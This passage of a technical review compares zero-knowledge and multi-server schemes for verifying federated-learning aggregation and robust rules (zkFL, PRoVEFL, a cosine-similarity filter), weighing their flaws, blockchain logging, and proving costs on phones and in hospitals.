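Rizzini and colleagues compiled a table of the overhead of proving aggregation in several systems. Besides zkFL, it includes VPFL, which relies on additive commitments, and VerifBFL, which uses a proof system that extends one running proof step by step.

| System | Model | Clients | Proving | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkFL | ResNet18 (photographs), 11.2 million parameters | 32 | 15 min | 7.5 min |
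| zkFL | ResNet50 (photographs), 23.5 million parameters | 32 | 55 min | 27 min |
| zkFL | Three-layer LSTM (text), 23.2 million parameters | 32 | 40 min | 20 min |
| VPFL | Small network for handwritten digits | 100 | 1.3 s | 0.7 s |
| VerifBFL | Small network for handwritten digits | 5 | 2.2 s | 0.5 s |

The models differ too much in size for a direct comparison, and zkFL's times may be too low. A zkFL client needs 10–20 minutes to compute its own commitments for ResNet18. Proving a statement about 32 clients' commitments should take far longer than computing one client's, so the 15 minutes probably do not cover proving the full statement.

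The reported upload sizes are also hard to reconcile. A commitment on the elliptic curve that zkFL uses normally takes 32 bytes, so one commitment per parameter should take 358 MB for ResNet18. zkFL reports a measured 238 MB, while Rizzini and colleagues list 44 MB, which is roughly the size of the plain update at four bytes per parameter. At 32 bytes per commitment, miners would receive about 11 GB from 32 clients in every round.

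Recording the hash on Ethereum, a public blockchain, would cost 20,000 gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for storage and computation. Storing a 1 MB model there would cost 625 million gas. The 20,000 gas doesn't include checking the proof. A check that takes several minutes is impractical on a public blockchain because every node has to repeat it. Rizzini and colleagues describe zkFL as deployed on Ethereum, but zkFL's published gas costs are calculated, and its measurements come from a prototype.

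zkFDL, a 2024 system by Ahmadi and Nourmohammadi, keeps the public inputs short by publishing one hash per update instead of millions of commitments. Since the hash of a sum is not the sum of the hashes, the server does need a SNARK here. It uses Groth16 to prove that the updates match the hashes and add up to the published result. For a small activity classifier, checking the proof cost 1.4 million gas with 10 clients and 1.8 million with 20, or about 40,000 for each additional client. As in zkFL, the server sees the updates.

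In 2025, Tang, Li and colleagues introduced a different system called zkFL for networks of drones and airships. The 2023 system adds up whatever the clients send, but in this one the server tries to detect malicious clients and adjusts their weights. It does this without a clean dataset or an estimate of the number of attackers. In every round, the server gives the clients a SNARK showing that it combined the updates correctly.

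### Rules that select or trim updates

When the weights depend on hidden updates, multiplying commitments is no longer enough. A verifier can't tell from the commitments $g^3h^{20}$ and $g^1h^{45}$ which committed number is larger, so it can't check whether the server discarded the right one. The server has to prove each comparison, usually with a range proof.

The amount of work depends heavily on the rule. A trimmed mean sorts the clients' values for each coordinate, discards the highest and lowest few, and averages the rest. Krum compares every pair of updates and keeps the single update closest to its neighbours. A similarity filter compares each update with one reference. For 30 clients and a million parameters, a straightforward proof would cover roughly the following:

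| Rule | Multiplications | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | Few | 29 million |
| Krum | 435 million | About 900 |
| Similarity filter | 30 million | 30 |

For the trimmed mean, the server can supply the values in sorted order and prove that each is at least as large as the one before it, which takes 29 comparisons per coordinate. It must also prove that the sorted list contains the original values.

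### PRoVEFL: two servers that check each other

Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVEFL*, avoid these proofs by letting the servers see a disguised version of the comparisons. Two or more servers hold pieces of a decryption key, and nobody can decrypt anything without all of them. They also generate an encrypted random number $r$ that none of them knows. With two servers, Krum works as follows:

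1. Each client publishes a commitment to every coordinate. It multiplies its update by $r$ under encryption and sends half of the encrypted coordinates to each server.
2. For every pair of clients, each server computes the squared differences in its half without decrypting the updates.
3. The servers jointly decrypt the squared differences, each of which contains the factor $r^2$.
4. Each server checks the other's results against the clients' commitments. If a check fails, an honest server withholds its share and the round stops.
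5. The servers add up the differences and apply Krum as usual.

Suppose A, B and a malicious C have the encoded updates $(3, -1)$, $(1, 2)$ and $(-40, 30)$. The squared distances are 13 between A and B, 2,810 between A and C, and 2,465 between B and C. With $r = 5$, the servers instead see 325, 70,250 and 61,625. The order is the same, so C is still identifiable as the outlier.

Checking a squared difference requires multiplying two committed numbers. Ordinary commitments only allow addition, so PRoVEFL uses a pairing, an operation $e$ for which $e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^{ab}$. Dividing the commitments to 3 and 1 gives $g^2$, and $e(g^2, g^2) = e(g, g)^4$. The servers set $g = g_0^r$, so with $r = 5$ this equals $e(g_0, g_0)^{100}$, which matches the decrypted value of $(5 \times 2)^2 = 100$.

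Neither a trimmed mean nor FLTrust requires a pairing. A trimmed mean needs only differences, and FLTrust, which weights updates by their similarity to a reference, needs only products with public numbers.

Both privacy and correctness depend on at least one honest server. Any server can also stop the round, since decryption needs all of them.

With 100 clients, 100,000 parameters and two servers, communication was 13 GB for Krum, 2.3 GB for the trimmed mean and 0.26 GB for FLTrust. Kasyap and colleagues say that PRoVEFL is up to ten times as fast as ELSA and 100 times as fast as Prio, but that comparison uses a simple limit on the largest coordinate. With this limit and the same numbers of clients and parameters, a client took 0.18 seconds, compared with 7.1 in ELSA, and a server took 1.5 seconds, compared with 3.8 in ELSA. In tests on small photographs, the three robust rules lost little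 accuracy when 40% of the clients were malicious.

An implementer would have to solve several problems in the published protocol. The most serious is that clients publish $g^u$ for each coordinate $u$ with no random number to hide it. Anyone can therefore find $u$ by trying possible values, as with the final parameters in PZKP-FL, so encrypting the updates achieves little.

A malicious client that works with a server can also recover $r$, because it knows its own update and can divide it out of a masked value. Kasyap and colleagues counter this by adding random noise to the masked values. But the published checks test for exact equality without accounting for the noise, so honest results would fail them.

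The published weight for FLTrust is the inner product of the client's update and the reference, divided by the length of the reference but not by the length of the update. A client that multiplies its update by ten therefore gets ten times the weight, which FLTrust is meant to prevent.

Kasyap and colleagues' protocol for Krum checks every pair of clients, so the work of checking grows with the number of clients, although they describe it as independent of that number. With 100 clients, there are 4,950 pairs with 50,000 coordinates each, which requires about 250 million cryptographic pairings per server. At a millisecond per pairing, the checks would take almost three days unless the server could batch them. Krum also outputs a single client's update, so publishing the result reveals that update completely.

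### Proving a similarity filter

Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, chose a rule that is easy to prove. Each client scales its update to length 1 and publishes signed commitments to the scaled coordinates and to the original length. It sends the server the numbers inside, so the server sees all updates in the clear. The server then does the following:

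1. It adds up the scaled updates $v_i$ to get a reference $s$.
2. It accepts client $i$ if the cosine of the angle between $v_i$ and $s$ is at least a public threshold $\tau$.
3. It restores the accepted updates to their original lengths and averages them.
4. It publishes the average with a zero-knowledge proof for the whole procedure.

Because $v_i$ has length 1, the server can prove the condition without divisions or square roots:

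$$\langle s, v_i\rangle \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \langle s, v_i\rangle^2 \ge \tau^2\,\|s\|^2.$$

For each client, the server commits to a 1 if it accepts the update and to a 0 if it rejects it. The server proves that each number is correct, multiplies each update by its number, and adds up the results. The proof doesn't reveal which clients the server rejected or how many.

Keeping these decisions secret makes it harder for attackers to find out how close they can get to the threshold. It also means that if the server rejects every update from a hospital with unusual patients, the hospital never learns this.

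The filter can misclassify updates even when the proof is valid. If A and B are honest and C submits $(-4.0, 3.0)$, the three scaled updates are about $(0.95, -0.32)$, $(0.45, 0.89)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$. Their sum is $(0.60, 1.18)$, which gives scores of 0.15 for A, 1.00 for B and 0.17 for C. Any threshold low enough to accept A also accepts C. The reference would be more reliable with more clients and a smaller share of attackers.

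The filter also ignores an update's length, so a client can multiply an acceptable update by 1,000 without changing its score, and step 3 restores the full length. At the prototype's threshold of 0.903, up to 43% of that length can point in a harmful direction at a right angle to the reference. The client has already committed to the length, so one additional range proof per client would prevent such scaling.

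Lesaignoux and colleagues tested six attacks with 10–40% malicious clients on handwritten characters, artificial tables and short texts. Compared with training without attackers, accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points with their rule, 2.8 with a coordinate-wise median and 4.1 with Krum. It fell by 1.8 points with FLAegis, their earlier defence, which is too complex to prove efficiently. On handwritten characters, the filter classified every client correctly under five of the attacks. Under the sixth, which keeps malicious updates close to the honest ones, it classified 91% of clients correctly with 10% attackers and 81% with 40%.

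They report that a prototype generated and checked the proofs within minutes and that the proofs take up hundreds of megabytes. Both time and size grow with the number of clients times the number of parameters. The modulus also limits the size of the model, because intermediate results must not wrap around. For $d$ parameters, $N$ clients and $\lambda$ binary digits of precision, the prime $q$ must satisfy

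$$d^2 N^2\, 2^{8\lambda} < q/2.$$

The prototype uses a 224-bit prime and 23 digits of precision. With 30 clients, it can therefore guarantee correct results only for models with up to about 25,000 parameters. A 256-bit prime and 24 digits would be enough for 1,000 clients and a million parameters.

The security proof assumes an append-only bulletin board, a deadline that fixes the set of submissions, and signatures that allow each client only one submission per round. It also assumes that the server doesn't help any client submit a vector that isn't scaled to length 1, unless clients prove the scaling themselves. The filter assumes that at most half of the clients are malicious.

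### What a public log adds

A commitment check or a SNARK shows that one result matches one list of updates. A dishonest server can still prepare two lists, produce a valid result for each, and send the two results to different clients. A shared log prevents this if the server has to record the list and result before anyone trains on the new model, and every client checks that its model matches the recorded result. If clients write their own submissions to the log, the log also exposes dropped clients, as described earlier.

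A log that only the server keeps doesn't protect clients, because the server can show them different versions of the log too, so several parties have to keep copies. A blockchain provides this but slows training, since clients should wait until each entry is final. The wait is about 15 minutes on Ethereum and an hour on Bitcoin. Over 100 rounds of training, that adds 25 hours on Ethereum or just over four days on Bitcoin. A few hospitals can get the same protection much faster if each keeps a copy and signs every new entry.

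Rizzini and colleagues distinguish between blockchains that only record events and those that also check proofs. In Federify and PZKP-FL, a smart contract even adds up the updates, so the server doesn't have to prove that it combined them correctly. Doing this on a public blockchain is affordable only for tiny models such as Federify's.

None of these mechanisms corrects a bad update. If the server correctly includes a poisoned update in the sum, the sum passes the check, and the log only ensures that everyone receives the same poisoned model.

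A server that controls registration can also invent a client that passes every check. It can create a key for client D, sign $(1.7, -2.3)$ with it and prove that the sum is correct. zkFL's security analysis claims that its proof prevents inserted updates because each update needs a client's signature, but here the server can produce that signature itself. Lesaignoux and colleagues suggest group signatures, which show that some registered client signed without revealing which one. These would hide honest clients' participation but also make D harder to spot. Ten hospitals can agree on their ten keys before training starts, so that an eleventh submission would reveal that the server had added a client.

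## Fitting the proof into an edge device's budget

Most client proofs run on the client's own device. A phone's owner can't rent more processors when proving is too slow, as a server operator can, so each proof has to fit within the phone's memory and battery limits and finish before the server's deadline.

### What a norm-bound proof costs

Bell and colleagues timed whole rounds of four training tasks on a laptop, with ordinary secure aggregation and with ACORN's norm-bound proof added. The difference between the two is the cost of the proof, and Rizzini and colleagues list the same cost in their survey:

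| Network | Parameters | Training per round | Proof, from ACORN's own timings | Proof, from the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network for handwritten digits | 19,000 | 1.2 s | 5.4 s | 3.9 s |
| LeNet-5 (small photographs) | 62,000 | 0.8 s | 17.4 s | 17.4 s |
| ResNet-20 (small photographs) | 273,000 | 20.8 s | 75.6 s | 75.6 s |
| LSTM (text) | 818,000 | 284 s | 226 s | 226 s |

Three of the four figures agree. The survey's 3.9 seconds for the smallest network is probably a mistake, because 5.4 seconds would give the same rate as the other three, about 0.28 milliseconds per parameter. These times are for an L∞ bound, and an L2 bound takes up to 5% longer. The proof adds only about 2 KB to each round's traffic, according to both the survey and ACORN's own figures.

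Proving time depends on the number of parameters, while training time also depends on how many examples the client uses. The LeNet-5 client makes two passes over only 1,024 photographs, so its proof takes 21 times as long as its training. The LSTM client trains on 69,440 text samples, and its proof takes less time than its training.

RiseFL's cost has a different shape. The client times that Zhu and colleagues measured, from 1,000 to a million parameters, fit the formula

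$$1.5\ \text{s} + 0.078\ \text{ms} \times d$$

almost exactly, where $d$ is the number of parameters. The fixed 1.5 seconds pays for the 1,000 random projections. For ResNet-20 the formula gives 23 seconds, less than a third of ACORN's time, although Zhu and colleagues used an older processor. But RiseFL uploads 32 bytes per parameter, or about 9 MB for this network, where an ACORN client sends about 0.5 MB. On a connection slower than about 1.3 megabits per second, the longer upload cancels the faster proof.

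Memory requirements are harder to determine because most of the published evidence comes from runs that failed. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, ACORN ran out of memory at a million parameters on a machine with 16 GB. But Bell and colleagues had produced ACORN client proofs of that size in just under five minutes on a laptop with the same amount of memory. Only their server ran out, starting at about 524,000 coordinates. The failure in Zhu and colleagues' later test was therefore probably due more to the software than to the method.

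The proof's structure sets a rough lower limit on memory use. ACORN folds two vectors that each have about eight entries per parameter. At 32 bytes per entry, the two vectors take up 512 bytes per parameter, and the public group elements that go with them need at least as much. Keeping all of this in memory takes at least 280 MB for ResNet-20 and 1 GB for a model with a million parameters. A laptop can easily spare that much, but phone operating systems tend to shut down background apps that use so much memory.

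### Timings on a phone

Bell and colleagues also ran the client's validation steps on a Pixel 6 Pro, a high-end phone from 2021. They report that it was three times slower than the laptop on average. The gap was wider for proofs alone, where the phone needed 8.2 seconds for 8,192 coordinates of 16 bits and the laptop needed 2.27, a factor of 3.6. The average slowdown is smaller because committing to the update, a much shorter step, slowed down by a factor of less than two.

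The phone therefore needs about one millisecond per parameter. At that rate, ResNet-20 takes four and a half minutes, the LSTM almost 14 minutes, and a model with ten million parameters nearly three hours. These are extrapolations from an eight-second run. A phone that computes for several minutes heats up and slows down, so the real times are probably longer.

Very little other evidence of this kind exists. The overhead table in the survey by Rizzini and colleagues lists laptop, desktop and server hardware, but no phones or single-board computers such as the Raspberry Pi. RiseFL's timings come from a laptop processor. If its client ran slower on a phone by the same factor of 3.6, it would need about 80 seconds for ResNet-20, but that guess is too rough to plan a deployment around.

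Energy use also has to be estimated. If the phone's processor draws three watts, a 273-second proof uses about 0.23 watt-hours, or 1.2% of a typical 19 watt-hour battery. That is tolerable for one proof, but 160 proofs would use almost two full charges, which is another reason to train only while phones are plugged in.

### From one round to a whole training run

The time a client needs for one round is roughly

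$$T = T_{\text{train}} + c\,d + \frac{8\,b\,d}{R},$$

where $c$ is the proving time per parameter, $b$ the number of bytes it uploads per parameter, and $R$ the speed of its connection in bits per second. Take ResNet-20 with ACORN on the phone. If training slows down by the same factor as proving, it takes 75 seconds. The proof takes 273 seconds, and the upload takes less than one second at five megabits per second. The total is 349 seconds, and the proof accounts for 78% of it.

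A designer can also start from a time limit and use the formula to find how many parameters a client can handle. If the server allows five minutes for the proof, an ACORN client on this phone can handle about 300,000 parameters.

Bell and colleagues trained ResNet-20 for 160 rounds. A client that takes part in all of them spends $160 \times 75.6$ seconds, or about 3.4 hours, on proofs with a laptop. The burden falls quickly if the server picks only some of the clients each time:

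| Share of clients picked per round | Expected rounds per client | Proving time, laptop | Proving time, phone (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 160 | 3.4 hours | 12 hours |
| 40% | 64 | 1.3 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 10% | 16 | 20 minutes | 73 minutes |
| 0.1% | 0.16 | 12 seconds | 44 seconds |

The last row is an average that hardly any client experiences. With a million phones and 1,000 picked per round, about 85% never generate a proof, and most of the others generate one, which takes four and a half minutes.

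Total proving time therefore rarely rules out a phone. One that charges for eight hours a night could produce about 105 of these proofs in that time. The difficulty is finishing each proof before its round closes.

### Making the update smaller

Proving time is proportional to the number of parameters, so the obvious way to reduce it is to send fewer of them. RoFL's random map, which shrinks the ResNet-20 update to 40,000 numbers, would reduce the time for an ACORN proof on the phone to about 40 seconds, but it would also lower accuracy by about three percentage points.

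Storing each number less precisely shrinks the upload but barely changes the proving time. ACORN took 76.2 seconds for 262,144 16-bit entries and 75.6 seconds for the 273,000 8-bit entries in the ResNet-20 task. The exception is an update whose entries are all 0 or 1, for which ACORN has a simpler proof. About a million such entries took 72 seconds, compared with 296 seconds for 16-bit entries. A client could use this proof if it reported only whether each parameter should go up or down, but the server would then not know by how much.

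Clients can also train for longer in each round. If they make four passes over their data instead of two and the server halves the number of rounds, total training time stays the same and total proving time halves. But clients with different data drift further apart between rounds, and their updates get larger, so the server has to loosen the norm bound.

Adapters save far more. LoRA, the best-known kind, freezes the existing weights, trains two thin matrices for each layer, and adds their product to that layer's weights. A layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 1,000 others has a million weights. With matrices of $1{,}000 \times 8$ and $8 \times 1{,}000$, the client trains only 16,000 numbers, and its ACORN proof takes about 16 seconds on the phone, down from 17 minutes.

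LoRA needs a model that already works reasonably well, because the thin matrices can express only a limited range of changes. It is also awkward to combine with secure aggregation, which averages the two matrices separately. Suppose each matrix is a single number, and one client has 1 and 1 while the other has $-1$ and $-1$. Both products are 1, so both clients propose the same change. But both averages are 0, so the combined change is 0. The multiplication also weakens a norm bound, since a client that doubles both matrices makes the change to the layer four times as large. Both problems disappear if all clients share one fixed matrix and train only the other, but this limits the possible changes further.

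Rizzini and colleagues see LoRA as a promising way to make proofs of training practical for large language models. LoRA saves less in a proof of training than in a proof of a norm bound, because the proof must still cover running every example forward through the frozen layers and passing gradients back through them. LoRA removes only the computation of gradients for the frozen weights, about a third of the multiplications.

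### Proving later

A client can send its update on time and prove it afterwards. In ZK-HybridFL, a system by Taherpour and Wang, clients prove their model's loss on private test data. Each client publishes its commitments, starts the next epoch of training and produces the proof in the background. The client has two epochs to deliver the proof.

The two-epoch allowance is too short by Taherpour and Wang's own figures, although they call it sufficient. A proof for MobileNetV2-0.5, a small image classifier designed for phones, took 76 seconds on a graphics card, while an epoch took 24 to 30 seconds, so two epochs last at most 60 seconds. A client that has to prove every epoch also falls further behind with each one. Ten epochs of 27 seconds take four and a half minutes, but the ten proofs take almost 13 minutes. Postponing proofs works only if the client gets some rounds off to catch up.

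Clients that drop out are a bigger problem when updates are masked. ZK-HybridFL publishes each model separately, so other clients can ignore a model whose proof never arrives. If a proof is missing and the server has only a masked sum, it must go back to the previous model, as described for RoFL. Suppose each of 1,000 honest phones has a 1% chance of going offline before it delivers its proof. The chance that all of them deliver is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%, so the server would undo almost every round.

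### Letting someone else prove

A faster machine could produce the proof for the phone, but it would need the update and the random numbers in the commitment, so whoever runs it could read everything the proof is meant to hide. This is harmless if the machine belongs to the phone's owner, but it defeats the purpose if the machine belongs to a company that works for the server.

The client could also split its secrets among several helpers that compute the proof together without seeing those secrets. Rizzini and colleagues mention such collaborative SNARKs as related research. For an ACORN-style proof, the client would have to share each coordinate and its three auxiliary squares, at 32 bytes each. That comes to 35 MB for ResNet-20, whereas the proof the client avoids computing is 2 KB. A client that can find two helpers who won't collude can use PINE instead.

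### Checking only some clients

The server could have every client commit to its update and then ask a random tenth of them for proofs. Going by the Pixel's timings, committing to a ResNet-20 update takes about four seconds, so the average client would spend about half a minute per round on commitments and proofs.

This works poorly for a norm bound because a single oversized update would probably escape the check, as with OPFL's audits. A sensible combination is to require proof of the norm bound from every client and a more computationally demanding proof from a few. Those few would still have to be able to produce it. Rizzini and colleagues cite reports of 6 to 22 minutes to prove a single training step of a medium-sized image classifier, and those times were not measured on a phone.

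### Who misses the deadline

Clients that answer too late count as dropouts. ACORN-detect aborts a round only if too many clients drop out. Bell and colleagues set the limit at 10% in their benchmarks.

Suppose 920 of 1,000 clients have a phone like the Pixel, 80 have an old one that is four times slower, and the deadline is ten minutes. Without proofs, the old phones finish their ResNet-20 training in about five minutes and take part. With proofs, the newer phones need six minutes and the old ones need 23. All 80 old phones miss the deadline in every round, and training continues without them because 8% is below the limit.

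The proofs have now removed a group of honest people from the data, and the group is probably not random. Owners of old phones are likely to be poorer on average, and in some countries they may be the majority. A keyboard model trained this way learns less about how they write. The operator is unlikely to notice this from the model's accuracy if it is measured only on clients that finish. But the server records which clients drop out, so the operator should compare completion rates across phone models before and after switching the proofs on.

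Waiting 25 minutes would let the old phones take part again, but the newer ones would have to stay connected for another 19 minutes because ACORN-detect needs more messages from them after the deadline. Some would disconnect, and the server would count those as dropouts instead.

If old phones finish some of the time, the server can correct for the missing ones. If one in five makes the deadline, counting its update five times restores the group's share of the average, but it also multiplies the norm bound by five for anyone who claims to have an old phone. In the earlier round of 100 clients with a bound of 2, an attacker could then shift the average by about 0.1 instead of 0.02. Inviting five times as many old phones keeps the limit per update intact, although an attacker claiming to have one would be invited more often.

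The fairest remedy is to choose a model and a proof that the slowest phones can handle. With a 40,000-number update and ACORN, the old phone would prove its bound in under three minutes and could finish within the original ten minutes. However, the loss of accuracy described above would affect everyone.

### Hospitals and banks

Researchers call training across many phones cross-device, and training across a few organisations cross-silo. A hospital in a consortium of ten usually takes part in every round, so it has to produce all 160 proofs. This takes 3.4 hours on one laptop thread, which is no burden for an organisation with its own servers. Adding processors reduces the time, but RoFL's client became only about three times as fast with eight times as many.

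Upload size also matters much less here. RiseFL's 31 MB per round for a million parameters would annoy a phone user on a mobile plan, but hospitals routinely send files that large. Zhu and colleagues had such users in mind. Their example is three hospitals training a diagnostic model on organ images, and two of their three test datasets consist of abdominal scans.

Deadlines are easier to set when the participants know one another. Ten hospitals can agree to let a round last overnight, and if one is late, someone can call and ask why. The call is worthwhile because losing one hospital may mean losing a tenth of the data.

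Proofs for large models are impractical even for them if the proof has to cover every parameter. The smallest version of the language model GPT-2 has 124 million parameters. At ACORN's rate on a laptop, proving a norm bound for it would take over nine hours per round and at least 124 GB of memory. The survey lists 117 seconds for using VerifiableFL to show that a GPT-2 update is admissible, but VerifiableFL relies on protected hardware and ran on a server processor and an Nvidia H100 graphics card. A hospital that wants to fine-tune a language model therefore has to choose between trusting such hardware and training only an adapter.

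Rizzini and colleagues call for a shared benchmark to test whether the more computationally demanding proofs can work across devices or only between organisations. The Pixel's timings suggest that a recent phone can prove norm bounds for updates of a few hundred thousand parameters if the server waits several minutes. No phone measurement comes close to showing whether phones can also produce proofs of training.
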